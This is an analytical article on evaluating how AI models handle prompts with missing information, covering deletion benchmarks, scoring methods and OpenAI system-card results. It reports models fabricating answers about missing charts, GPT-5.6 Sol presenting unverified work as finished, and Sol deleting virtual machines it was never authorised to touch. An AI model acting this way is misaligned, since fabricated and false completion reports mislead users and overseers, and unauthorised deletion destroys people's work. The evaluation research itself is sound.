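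The experts' judgement then becomes part of the score. *InsufficiencyBench* measures how well models identify the missing elements with F2, which combines precision P (the share of the elements a model names that are really missing) and recall R (the share of the missing elements that it names):

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

The formula gives recall more weight, so overlooking a missing fact lowers the score more than raising an unnecessary one. None of the ten models scored above 0.46, and the median recall was 0.44. Some models hedged on everything, while others based their answers on facts they had made up. Without the complete queries, a model that always hedges would look careful.

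Those scores are reliable only if the attorneys' lists are accurate and complete. A model loses recall if it leaves out a listed fact that would not have changed the advice, and it loses precision if it raises a relevant fact that the attorney overlooked. A second attorney can check an item by answering it twice, with a different value for the missing fact each time. If the advice is the same, that fact probably wasn't needed, at least for those two values.

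### Running the task without the detail

Pu and colleagues test whether the removed information was needed by running agents on the shortened tasks. Their pipeline, LHAW, starts with tasks that agents can complete with the full prompt, since a failure on the shortened version means little if the agent would have failed anyway. For SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real software repairs, they started with 731 tasks and kept the 417 with at least three tests that a correct repair must turn from failing to passing. They then selected 100 that each of three reference models had solved at least once in three tries.

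A language model then lists the details that could be removed from each prompt. It labels each one as a goal (what to produce), a constraint (how to do it), an input (where to find the data) or context (background such as jargon and business rules). The researchers can also give the model a successful run or the grading checkpoints to help it identify which details the work depends on.

The model gives each detail two scores, using only the values 0, 0.5 and 1. Criticality estimates how much damage a wrong value would do, and guessability estimates how likely an agent is to recover the right value once the detail is gone. Together they determine which details to remove first:

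priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

These cases follow the scoring instructions given to the model:

| Detail | Criticality | Guessability | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required name of the output file | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Name of an input file that the agent could find by listing a folder | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Essential value that the prompt also gives elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cosmetic detail that nobody could guess | 0 | 0 | 0 |

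The formula is crude because each score has only three levels, so the priority can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1. A discoverable detail whose absence would ruin the task gets the same priority as one that nobody could guess but whose absence would only make the result somewhat worse. The scores are also just a model's predictions, so Pu and colleagues use them to pick candidates and then run the tasks to check.

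Next, the pipeline instructs the rewriting model to shorten the prompts by removing every occurrence of one or two details, using one of the strategies already described, such as deletion. The rewriting model also writes the question a good agent should ask and predicts what will go wrong if the agent assumes the wrong value.

Finally, an agent attempts each shortened task several times, typically three. Pu and colleagues record the end state of each run, meaning which of the task's checkpoints it passed, and sort the variants into four classes. The 233 candidates that deletion produced for TheAgentCompany divided like this:

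| Class | Successful runs | End states | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | None | One or more | 146 |
| Divergent | At least one | More than one | 54 |
| Benign | All | One | 15 |
| New task | None | One, which completes the shortened task | 18 |

If every run fails in the same way, the variant could be outcome-critical or a new task. A judge model therefore reads the shortened prompt and the agent's final responses, and checks whether the agent gave the same answer every time and completed the task as written. This catches requests like the one that lost its age range. But the judge has to decide what counts as an unstated assumption, so this step still depends on interpretation.

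Three runs are also too few to show that an agent can't succeed. An agent that guesses correctly 30% of the time has a 34% chance (0.7³) of failing all three, and the variant would then be wrongly labeled outcome-critical. With ten runs, that chance falls to about 3%.

The results from TheAgentCompany have another weakness. Agents rarely completed its tasks in full, so Pu and colleagues accepted 13 tasks on which the reference models passed at least half the checkpoints on average. For four of the 13, no reference model had fully completed the task, even with the complete prompt. An agent that can't finish a task will fail every shortened version of it, whatever the evaluator removes.

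This probably inflated the number of outcome-critical variants. For the 40 in the final set, the models' success rates on the matching complete prompts were only 45% to 63%, compared with 80% to 100% for the benign variants. Removing the details cut success on the outcome-critical variants to between 2% and 15%, but agents would have failed many of these tasks anyway. A stricter test would label a variant outcome-critical only if the same agent usually completes the full version.

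### Why need depends on the agent

A detail that one agent needs may be unnecessary for another. The final SWE-Bench Pro set has 31 variants labelled outcome-critical. The table gives the share that each model solved at least once in three attempts, without being able to ask a question:

| Model | Complete prompt | Detail removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 39% |
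| Gemini 3 Pro | 84% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved almost half of the tasks that agents supposedly could not do without the missing detail, and GPT-5.2 solved none.

GPT-5.2 solved every divergent and benign variant but none of the outcome-critical ones. This doesn't show that it is much worse at coping with gaps, because it would get exactly these scores if its own runs had been used to assign the labels. A variant counts as outcome-critical when the agent never succeeds, and as divergent or benign when it succeeds at least once. If the labels did come from GPT-5.2's runs, its 0% is true by definition. The results for the other three models are more informative because they show how poorly the labels carry over from one agent to another.

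Results supported the labels better on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that use online tools, where no model solved more than 14% of the 50 outcome-critical variants without asking. One likely reason for the difference is that a software agent has a whole codebase to search. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that agents can work out missing information by exploring their surroundings, for example by listing a folder's contents.

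The results for different kinds of detail fit this explanation. On SWE-Bench Pro, the four models solved 78% to 91% of the variants that were missing an input, such as a file's location, but only 57% to 64% of those missing part of the goal. On MCP-Atlas, missing inputs were about as damaging as missing goals, and the models solved 35% to 49% of both. A model can find a file in a codebase more easily than it can work out what the user wanted, but the variants also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

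An outcome-critical label should therefore specify the agent and the tools it had. A label from an older model may be out of date, because a newer model could find or infer the missing information.

### How deleted information leaks back

A tool's name can reveal a missing detail, just as the column headings revealed the deleted payroll instruction. If the shop's assistant has a tool called "refund_to_original_card", deleting the card number hides very little. Evaluators can search the files, tool descriptions and earlier messages for the deleted text, but this finds only exact copies and would miss the tool's name, which doesn't contain "Visa" or "0932".

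Convention is harder to block because models learn it in training. Yang and colleagues measured its effect with 20 requirements for each of three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements for its job, so all the prompts for a job were similarly demanding. Every requirement was stated in some prompts and missing from others.

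Leaving out a requirement reduced how often models met it by 22.6% on average. The 41.1% figure given earlier is the share of cases in which models still met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as starting with a summary, and 22.9% for requirements that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Deleting a formatting instruction will therefore often leave no gap.

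Yang and colleagues took some of their requirements from prompts that developers had published, and models met 65.2% of those without being told to. An evaluator who deletes random lines from a real application's instructions may therefore mostly remove requirements the model would meet anyway. Whether a model meets an unstated requirement can also change when the company updates it. After one update in 2024, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to make its answers easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for that.

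A model can also get the right answer by choosing the most likely one. Qwen3-30B probably did this when it answered roughly 60% to 70% of the MediQ cases from the opening information. The prompt encouraged guessing by requiring the model to pick one of the listed answers.

This result shows that a logical proof and a trial can give different answers about whether information is needed. If a patient's first symptoms fit two diseases, the remaining details are logically necessary to tell them apart. But if one disease is much more common, a model that always picks it will usually be right, so the details may seem unnecessary in a trial. To test whether a model recognises a gap, an evaluator should require that the deletion leaves more than one answer possible. Evaluators should run the task if they want to know how much the gap reduces performance.

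MT-InfoSeek makes guessing less effective by using the same incomplete problem with different hidden answers. For example, if the opening facts fit two diseases, the evaluator tests one case of each, so a model that always gives the more common disease gets only half right. Huang and colleagues built 9,006 such cases from 5,251 problems.

Models may also have seen the complete version of a task in training, because GSM8K and many software repair tasks are online with their solutions. This would be fairly easy to detect with James's sprints. Nothing in the shortened problem suggests 60 metres, so a model that answers 540 has probably seen the original. If the evaluator changes the length to 70 metres before deleting it, the intended answer becomes 630, and a model gets no credit for remembering 540. Software tasks are harder to protect this way, because changing a detail may mean rewriting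 the code and its tests.

### Which details matter most

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tried to rank the details that help with software repairs by how much they matter. They started with 112 issues (reports of software faults) that experts had already rated as badly underspecified, and used the experts' explanations to define six categories of missing information. GPT-5 then rewrote each of 500 issues from SWE-Bench Verified, another set of software repairs, three times, leaving out a random selection of the categories present. The researchers read 50 of the rewrites to check that the selected information had been removed and the rest kept.

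They ran a coding agent on 700 of the rewritten issues. Its success rate was 43.8% with the complete issues and 23.7% with the incomplete ones. The rate fell by less than half, which means many of the deletions can't have made the issue unsolvable.

To divide the credit among the categories, Vijayvargiya and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among its contributors. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time with neither an error message nor a version number, 40% with only the error message, 30% with only the version number, and 60% with both. The error message adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second. The version number adds 10 or 20. Averaging over the two orders gives

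error message = (20 + 30) / 2 = 25 points

version number = (10 + 20) / 2 = 15 points

The two values add up to the full gain of 40 points. Testing each detail only by itself would give values of 20 and 10 points, which leaves out the extra benefit of having both.

Six categories give too many combinations to test each one thoroughly, so the researchers trained a statistical model to predict success from which categories were present, and calculated the values from its predictions. They then averaged the sizes of the values, ignoring their signs. A high score means that a category strongly influenced the prediction.

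Information about the error scored highest, at 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098, expected behaviour at 0.057 and references to outside material at 0.036. The researchers suggest that an error message helps the agent find the faulty code, which makes sense. However, the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers describe the order as a trend rather than a firm ranking. The results also come from a single agent, the open model Seed OSS 36B.

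They also argue that the information people most often leave out isn't the most important. The table of categories lists error information as missing from 65% of the 112 issues and expected behaviour from 33%, but the discussion of the results swaps the two percentages. If the table is right, the most commonly missing category is also the most important one, and their main example doesn't support the argument.

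Version and environment details support the argument better, because they were missing from only 3% of the issues but had a comparatively high score. An evaluator who removed each category as often as it was missing from those issues would rarely test what happens when the software version is unknown.

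## Tests that remove an image or attachment

An evaluator can avoid most of the trouble of editing a prompt by removing an attachment and leaving the text unchanged. Suppose a customer writes, "Does the damage in this photo qualify for a refund?" but forgets to attach the photo. Her message needs no editing, and the shop's assistant can't judge damage it hasn't seen. It should tell her that no photo arrived, rather than make up a crack near the handle and say it qualifies.

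A missing photo is about the easiest gap for a model to notice, because the customer's message mentions the photo and the model only has to check whether it received one. A model that fails this test will probably miss subtler gaps too, but one that passes may still miss them.

### OpenAI's missing-chart test

OpenAI removed every image from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers, and measured the share of responses that a classifier labelled deceptive. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, gives a rate of 0.87 for o3, OpenAI's previous leading reasoning model, and 0.09 for its successor, gpt-5-thinking.

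OpenAI calls a response deceptive when it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions the model took. Suppose a prompt asks "What is the highest value on the y-axis?" but the chart is missing. A model might recognize this in its reasoning, decide to guess, and answer "0.8" as if it had read the number off the axis, which fits the definition. Another model might give the same wrong answer without detecting that the chart is missing, in which case it conceals nothing in its reasoning. The published rate doesn't show how many of o3's failures were of each kind.

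A model can notice a problem and still not report it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes tests with unreliable tools and impossible coding tasks, in which GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes recognised in its reasoning that its tools were unavailable. In some of these cases it planned to say so, but its final response could still present unverified work as finished. Training such a model to check its inputs more carefully wouldn't solve the problem.

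The CharXiv test also doesn't penalize excessive caution, so a model that always replies "I can't see an image" gets a perfect score. Running the same questions with the charts included would expose such a model, but OpenAI's table of deception results doesn't include a score for that.

### The higher rates for GPT-5.2

Four months later, the results got worse. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, splits the missing-chart questions by how strictly they dictate the form of the answer:

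| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing chart, strict output rules | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing chart, lenient output rules | 34.1% | 54% |
| Broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Real user traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |

OpenAI attributes part of the rise to prompts with instructions such as "Only output an integer". A model can't obey that instruction and also report that the chart is missing, and GPT-5.2 tended to obey.

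The figures only partly support OpenAI's explanation. Strict rules made no difference to GPT-5.1's rate and added about 35 percentage points to GPT-5.2's. But the explanation doesn't account for the 20-point rise in GPT-5.2's rate on the lenient prompts, where the model was freer to mention the missing chart.

It can be fair to fail a model for answering "7" when the chart is missing, even if the prompt asked for only an integer. Someone who asks for only an integer is often feeding the answers into a program. The program would store the "7" alongside the genuine readings, and nobody would learn that the chart was missing. A sentence about the missing chart would probably cause an error, which is inconvenient but alerts someone. To test whether the model notices the missing chart without forcing it to break the format, an evaluator could change the instruction to "Output an integer, or NA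 if you can't determine it." If the model still answers "7", the format instruction doesn't explain the failure.

The failure rates for GPT-5 (9%) and GPT-5.1 (34%) are not directly comparable because OpenAI counted responses classified as deceptive in August but measured whether the model attempted an answer in December. A reply such as "No chart came through, but accuracy plots usually go up to 1" attempts an answer but is not deceptive. The comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is more reliable because both models' figures come from the same table.

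### OpenAI's tests in 2026

The contents lists for OpenAI's later GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards include no missing-image test, so those cards offer no direct way to continue this series. OpenAI instead began to estimate deception by replaying real conversations. In the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the researchers took users' conversations with GPT-5.2, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelled the new replies automatically.

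That card does report one result about missing information. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, GPT-5.4 asked for context much less often than GPT-5.2. OpenAI says the benefits include better precision when the context is sufficient, and the main weaknesses include poorer context-seeking when information may be missing. The result suggests that a newer model isn't always more likely to ask for missing context, though this wasn't a test with missing images.

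Replaying real conversations avoids artificial prompts, but it can introduce gaps because OpenAI first removes identifying details. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than its predecessor in these replays. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details produced false positives, but doesn't explain how. One possibility is that a reply mentions a detail from the original conversation, and the labelling model marks it as invented because the detail has been removed.

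For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also left out conversations that included images or other media. Messages from people who forgot to attach a picture contain only text, so some may still be in the sample. But OpenAI reports the results in broad categories, such as concealed uncertainty (down 10%) and misrepresenting completed work (down about 30%), so they don't show how the model handles a forgotten attachment.

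In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the test most similar to the missing-chart test uses a broken tool instead of a missing image. The model receives a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge the limitation. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. On coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonest reports, Sol failed four times as often.

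These ratios show a large improvement but not how often Astra still fails. A tenfold difference could mean 50% against 5%, or 1% against 0.1%. OpenAI also ran the tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage this behaviour, so its users should encounter fewer failures than the tests recorded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, still includes the test with the broken search tool, alongside one called "Blocker Deception". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, also includes "Blocker Deception".

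OpenAI also describes Astra as better at asking focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, and at filling routine gaps from context. A missing chart is a clear case for asking. Still, a product description is weaker evidence than a failure rate. A broken search tool also differs from a missing image because it usually returns an error that the model can notice. When a user forgets an attachment, often the only sign is that the message refers to something that isn't there.

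### Other missing inputs

Anthropic tests for a wider group of failures that it calls input hallucinations, in which a model responds as though it had received something that was not in its input. Some of the prompts refer to missing attachments, and some have unfilled placeholders.

A model can learn to spot a placeholder by its curly brackets, but to notice a missing attachment, it has to compare what the message mentions with what it received. An evaluator who combines the two tests should also publish separate scores, because a model could improve the combined score just by getting better at spotting brackets.

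An attachment can also be present but wrong. Some of the coding tasks in OpenAI's December tests didn't match the codebase the model was working in, as if the user had opened the wrong project. GPT-5.2 tended to write the missing codebase from scratch. OpenAI considers this unintended but arguably benign, because the model made a real attempt and didn't falsely claim success. That seems fair as a judgement about honesty, but the response was still poor, because the user already had the program somewhere else and only needed a short message about the mismatch.

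Mishandling missing information can do more harm when the model can delete things. During OpenAI's internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, a user authorised it to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), numbered 1, 2 and 3 in OpenAI's summary. The model couldn't find them where it looked, so it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without the user's approval. It killed active processes and removed working files by force, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost. This is the same basic error as describing a chart that was never attached, because in both cases the model carries on with something else when it can't find what the request named.

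### Training on the situation the test uses

Before testing gpt-5-thinking on this kind of problem, OpenAI trained it on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle nobody could remove, some relied on tools that the researchers had disabled, and others were user requests from which they had removed important content. OpenAI's example of the last kind is a question about an image that isn't available, which is also what the CharXiv test contains.

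OpenAI also ran AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that a model should decline because they are underspecified, ill-posed or impossible to answer. There, recall (the share of such questions on which the model did abstain) rose only from 0.44 to 0.53. Subtracting recall from 1 gives the share it missed, which makes the four results easier to compare:

| Test | o3's failure rate | gpt-5-thinking's failure rate | Relative fall |
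|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv without images | 0.87 | 0.09 | 90% |
| Broken browsing tools | 0.61 | 0.11 | 82% |
| Coding deception | 0.47 | 0.17 | 64% |
| AbstentionBench, missed abstentions | 0.56 | 0.47 | 16% |

The model improved most on the first three tests, which resemble the three kinds of training task. One possible explanation is that it learned to report a missing image when a question mentions one, but didn't learn to check more generally whether it has enough information to answer.

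GPT-5.2's results also fit this explanation. A firm habit of reporting missing inputs should survive an instruction like "Only output an integer", but GPT-5.2 mostly stopped reporting missing charts when given such an instruction. However, it may have noticed that the charts were missing and prioritized the format, in which case the fault was in how it ranked two instructions.

The contrast with AbstentionBench is only weak evidence of narrow learning. The tests measure different things, since a model can fail to abstain without deceiving anyone. Noticing that an image is missing is also much easier than noticing that a question rests on a false assumption, so even a general improvement could show up mostly on the missing-image test. gpt-5-thinking also differs from o3 in many ways besides this training. OpenAI hasn't published the training prompts, so outsiders can't tell how many involved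 images or whether any resembled CharXiv's questions.

However, the same card also reports lower hallucination rates on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models can answer from memory or decline. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking's rate was 0.40, slightly below o3's 0.46. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini scored 0.26, against 0.75 for its predecessor, o4-mini, and OpenAI says the smaller model is much better at abstaining. So at least one model in the family declines far more often than its predecessor on questions that have nothing to do with missing images. This could be because OpenAI also trained the GPT-5 models separately to make fewer factual errors.

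OpenAI is more explicit about this kind of overlap when discussing the GPT-5.2 card's tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. It warns that the test prompts come from the same data as the training prompts, so the scores don't show how the model would handle new attacks. The missing-chart results deserve similar caution, even if the training never used CharXiv itself.

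Developers can reduce the overlap between training and tests. After GPT-6 Astra's training had ended, OpenAI built some of its tests of whether the model respects restrictions. In its tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), half the prompts came from an attacking model that had produced none of the training data. Similarly, an evaluator could train a model on prompts with missing images and documents, then test it with a missing voice recording or a message that says "see the email below" with no email below it. Better still, the developer could train two copies of a model, include missing images in only one copy's training, and compare them. If both copies reported missing charts equally well, narrow learning would be an unlikely explanation.

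### How realistic the test is

People forget attachments, and uploads fail. Removing the attachment from a prompt reproduces these cases exactly, because a customer who forgets her photo sends the same words she would have sent with it. Few other removal operators reproduce a real situation so exactly.

The CharXiv questions themselves are less realistic. A benchmark question calls for one precise value and may specify the format of the answer. Someone using a chatbot is more likely to write "what does this show?" or "is this bad??" These vaguer questions give the model less to build a plausible answer on, but they are also a weaker hint that an image should be there. The benchmark's precise wording may also make the prompt look like a test, which could change how the model behaves.

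GPT-5.2's results show how far the test can diverge from ordinary use. Its missing-chart rates rose sharply while its deception rate in real traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. Both can be true because missing images are presumably rare. Suppose one message in a thousand refers to an image that isn't there. Even if the failure rate on those messages rose from 34.3% to 88.8%, the overall rate would increase by only

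0.001 × (88.8 − 34.3) ≈ 0.05 percentage points

which would be invisible next to a fall of six points. The missing-chart test is therefore a poor guide to how often users are deceived overall. It is more useful for predicting what happens to the one user in a thousand who forgot the image, and an average over all traffic would hide that user's experience.

The strict prompts look the most artificial, but they may be the most realistic for software developers. A company that extracts numbers from thousands of scanned charts could easily use the instruction "Only output an integer", and if one upload fails, no person reads the reply. The lenient prompts are closer to what people write when chatting with an assistant, though still too tidy. An evaluator could make them more realistic by taking messages that real users sent with attachments, with their permission, and removing only the attachments.

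## Scoring what a model does with an incomplete prompt

When a chart is missing, a model either reports the problem or it doesn't. A message like "Please refund my order" can lead to more outcomes. The assistant might ask which order the customer means, guess the right one, guess the wrong one, or ask two questions and still pick the wrong one. Evaluators report several scores because no single score separates these outcomes.

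### Task success and the rate of asking

The simplest measure is the drop in task success from the complete prompt to the incomplete one in a matched pair. It counts asking a sensible question as a failure, the same as refunding the wrong order.

The size of the drop also depends on how many tries the model gets. Pu and colleagues count a task as solved if the agent succeeds at least once in three tries. An assistant that picks one of three orders at random has a 33% chance of being right, but a 70% chance (1 − (2/3)³) of being right at least once in three tries. A customer gets only one refund, so the 33% chance is what matters to her.

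Evaluators can also count how often the model asks a question. They need the rate on complete prompts too, to catch a model that always asks. Failing to ask on an incomplete prompt is a false negative, and asking on a complete one is a false positive.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured both kinds of error with Ambig-SWE. They had GPT-4o summarise each of the 500 software issues in SWE-Bench Verified and told it to make the summary too abstract for a coding agent to solve the issue from it. On average, the summaries kept about 18% of the original words. In the full setting, the agent gets the original issue and comments from the project's developers. In the hidden setting, it gets only the summary. In the interactive setting, it gets the summary and can question a simulated user who has the original issue.

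To test detection, the researchers gave each agent either the original issue or the summary at random, and told it that it could ask questions. A neutral instruction told it to ask if anything was unclear. A moderate one told it to check for missing details before starting, and a strong one said its success depended on having all the relevant details. Each cell below gives the accuracy, followed in brackets by the false positive rate and the false negative rate:

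| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% (8%, 44%) | 74% (10%, 42%) | 89% (3%, 18%) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% (0%, 81%) | 84% (24%, 9%) | 76% (36%, 10%) |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% (0%, 97%) | 57% (2%, 90%) | 63% (6%, 66%) |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% (30%, 31%) | 57% (8%, 83%) | 51% (4%, 94%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% (46%, 57%) | 47% (95%, 9%) | 52% (93%, 6%) |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% (0%, 100%) | 50% (0%, 100%) | 50% (0%, 100%) |

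These models came out in 2024 and 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the table describes the agents of 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result, 89% under strong encouragement, but it still failed to ask about 18% of the summaries. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any of the instructions.

Qwen still scored 50% because about half of the prompts were complete. With an even split,

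accuracy = 1 − (false positive rate + false negative rate) / 2

so a model that never asks and a model that always asks both score 50%. Llama 3.1 came close to always asking. Under strong encouragement, it asked about 93% of the complete issues and 94% of the summaries, and its accuracy was 52%. Someone who saw only the two accuracy figures would think that Llama and Qwen behaved alike.

The even split also understates the share of questions that would be unnecessary if most requests were complete. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests have a gap. At the rates in the table, Claude Sonnet 3.5 with the moderate instruction would ask about 91 of those, but also about 216 of the 900 complete requests, so 70% of its questions would be unnecessary. For Claude Sonnet 4 with the strong instruction, the figure would be 25%. Qwen would ask no questions, and its accuracy would rise to 90%.

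The wording of the instruction affects the score as much as the choice of model does. Claude Sonnet 3.5's false negative rate fell from 81% to 9% when the instruction changed from neutral to moderate, while DeepSeek-V2 asked fewer questions the more the researchers encouraged it to ask. The test counts only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that searches the code first and asks on its fifth turn counts as having failed to notice the missing information, although searching first is often more considerate.

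### Simulated users

To judge whether an agent's questions were useful, rather than just count them, evaluators need someone to answer them. Hiring people to answer thousands of questions about software would be slow and expensive, so evaluators use a simulated user, a language model that has the removed information and replies to the agent.

In Ambig-SWE, GPT-4o plays the person who reported the issue. Its instructions are to answer from the original issue and the developers' comments, stay in character, keep replies short, and say "I don't have that information" when it doesn't know. For this experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues told the agents that they had to ask questions, because most wouldn't otherwise, and limited them to three exchanges.

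Every model solved more issues in the interactive setting than in the hidden one, by up to 74% in relative terms, and solved the most in the full setting. With interaction, Qwen 3 Coder solved 46% of the issues, Claude Sonnet 4 41.8%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 39.6% and Claude Haiku 3.5 26.8%.

Evaluators describe this kind of recovery in two ways that are easy to confuse. If H, I and F are the success rates in the hidden, interactive and full settings, then

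share of full performance = I / F

share of the loss recovered = (I − H) / (F − H)

Suppose a model solves 30% of issues in the hidden setting, 40% in the interactive setting and 50% in the full setting. In the interactive setting it reaches 80% of its full performance, but it recovers only half of the 20 points it lost in the hidden setting. Even if asking questions hadn't helped at all, it would have reached 60% of its full performance. Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of their full performance, but in their takeaway they describe the same number as the share of the gap recovered, which is a much stronger claim.

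Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 61% of its full performance, which the researchers take as a sign that training doesn't teach newer models to use answers well. That may be right, but its rate in the full setting works out to about 69%, against roughly 50% for Sonnet 3.5, so its score could drop further without the details. Three exchanges may also be too few to convey everything the harder issues need.

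The number of questions an agent asks is a poor predictor of its success. Qwen 3 Coder averaged 6.02 questions and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 4.03, but their success rates were similar. The researchers estimated how much information each agent had obtained by measuring how much the answers changed a numerical representation of the task. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 obtained almost the same amount, but Sonnet solved about 50% more issues. Some questions were too vague to help, such as Llama's "Are there any existing workarounds?" DeepSeek's questions were often too specific, asking about details of the code that the user couldn't be expected to know.

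The information given to the simulated user also affects the score. In Ambig-SWE, it includes which files need changing. Many people who report a fault wouldn't know that, so the simulated user is more helpful than most real ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of the issues for which it obtained file locations and 37.9% of the rest. This comparison is imperfect because the agent chose when to ask, and did so on only 9% of issues. Qwen 3 Coder did worse when it had the locations, apparently because it searched for the files again.

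Pu and colleagues' simulated user was even more helpful at first. It saw the complete prompt, the shortened prompt and a list of what they had removed, and was told to work out what was missing and supply the exact values. An agent that asked "Is there anything else I should know?" could receive the deleted detail in full, whereas a real customer who forgot to mention her order number would probably say no. For MCP-Atlas, the benchmark of tasks with online tools, Pu and colleagues wrote stricter instructions. The simulated user may give only information from the original prompt and should otherwise say it isn't sure or can't remember.

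An evaluator can check how much this matters by running the same agent with a helpful simulated user, a terse one, and one who has forgotten the missing detail. If the agent's advantage over other agents disappears with the terse user, the advantage came partly from how the user was simulated.

### Gain per question

Every question interrupts someone, so Pu and colleagues also measure how much each one achieves. These are their results on 100 shortened MCP-Atlas tasks, with three attempts at each:

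| Model | Trials with a question | Questions per asking trial | Success without asking | Success with asking | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 1.73 | 42% | 74% | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 1.10 | 47% | 78% | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 1.11 | 39% | 71% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 1.06 | 46% | 72% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 1.05 | 44% | 65% | 0.15 |

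These models are from late 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. Gain per question is the rise in success, in percentage points, divided by the number of questions asked across all trials. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 31 points from about 207 questions, or 0.15 per question. With 100 tasks, one point is one extra task solved, so Opus asked about seven questions for each extra task and GPT-5.2 about fifteen.

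The published counts don't quite agree. Another table in the same paper lists 280 trials with questions for GPT-5.2 and 132 for Gemini 3 Flash, which would be 93% and 44% of 300. The gain-per-question figures match these lower counts.

A model can get a high gain per question by asking very little. On TheAgentCompany's simulated office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question of any model, 0.24, but it asked in only 18% of trials and gained 4.8 points. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 7.1 points, but its gain per question was 0.08. The measure also counts "Which file, which format and which deadline?" as one question, and bundled questions like this were the most common fault that Pu and colleagues' judge model found.

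The asking rates in the table cover only shortened prompts, so they don't show how often models ask when nothing is missing (the false positive rate). The closest substitute is the asking rate on the 20 benign tasks, which agents can complete without the missing detail. If GPT-5.2 asked in 280 of 300 trials, it must have asked in at least 40 of the 60 benign ones. The judge also flagged GPT-5.2 for asking too much in 38% of the trials where it asked questions, the highest share of the five models. But the agents' instructions included a warning that the task "may be missing critical information", so a model could reasonably have interpreted them as a request to ask questions.

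Describing the user differently changed the rate as well. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was a supervisor waiting to answer its questions or that the user was a busy executive it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Here they measured the gain in checkpoints, the intermediate goals of a task:

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 trials | Gain in checkpoints passed |
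|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points |
| None | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Waiting supervisor | 266 | 25.6 points |

Going from the executive to no description added 62 questions and 6.6 points, or about 0.11 points per extra question. Going from no description to the supervisor added 80 questions and 2.3 points, or about 0.03 per extra question. The gain from the next question is more useful than the average over all questions for deciding whether an agent should ask more, because the average doesn't show this decline.

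### Finishing the task and following the rules

A single success score can also hide the difference between failing to finish a task and breaking the rules. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) scores the two separately. It adapts 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions and compiling sales reports, and includes six incomplete variants of each, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. In one task, the complete prompt asks for the number of lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal asks for "a suitable summary", and the version with a missing goal names the file without asking for anything.

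The researchers ran five models in four harnesses (the software that feeds a model information and carries out its actions). They ran each combination three times on each version of each task, for 20,160 runs in all. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, two versions of DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3, so this is the most recent evidence in this section, although OpenAI has since released GPT-6.

| Prompt | Finished | Followed the rules | Both | Asked a question | Estimated success with answers |
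|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

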